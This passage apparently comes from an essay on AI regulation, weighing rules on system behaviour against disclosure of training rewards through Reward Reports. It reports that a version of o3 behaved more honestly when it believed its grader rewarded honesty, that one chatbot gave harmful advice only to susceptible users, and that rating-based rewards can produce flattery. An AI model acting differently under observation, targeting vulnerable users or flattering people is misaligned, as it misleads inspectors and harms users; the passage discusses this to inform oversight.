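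Perhaps the most serious objection is that rules should target behaviour instead of training. Any harm comes from what a system does, whichever reward produced it. A supervised recommender retrained every week can also steer its users, but a law about rewards might not cover it. A ban on deception would apply to any system, even after laboratories adopted a new training method.

Gilbert and colleagues reply that examining only the finished system is too late. To address the problem of retrained recommenders, they propose applying Reward Reports to any system that its owners repeatedly optimise, whether or not the owners call it reinforcement learning.

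Tests of behaviour can also miss problems. The late version of o3 broke its promise far less often when it believed that its grader rewarded honesty, so an inspector who was obviously testing for honesty might see only its better behaviour. Williams and colleagues' chatbot gave harmful advice only to susceptible users, so a test with typical users would have found little wrong.

Rules about behaviour can set the standard a system must meet, while information about its rewards helps inspectors decide what to test. For example, an inspector who knows that a chatbot's reward includes users' ratings has reason to check whether it flatters them.
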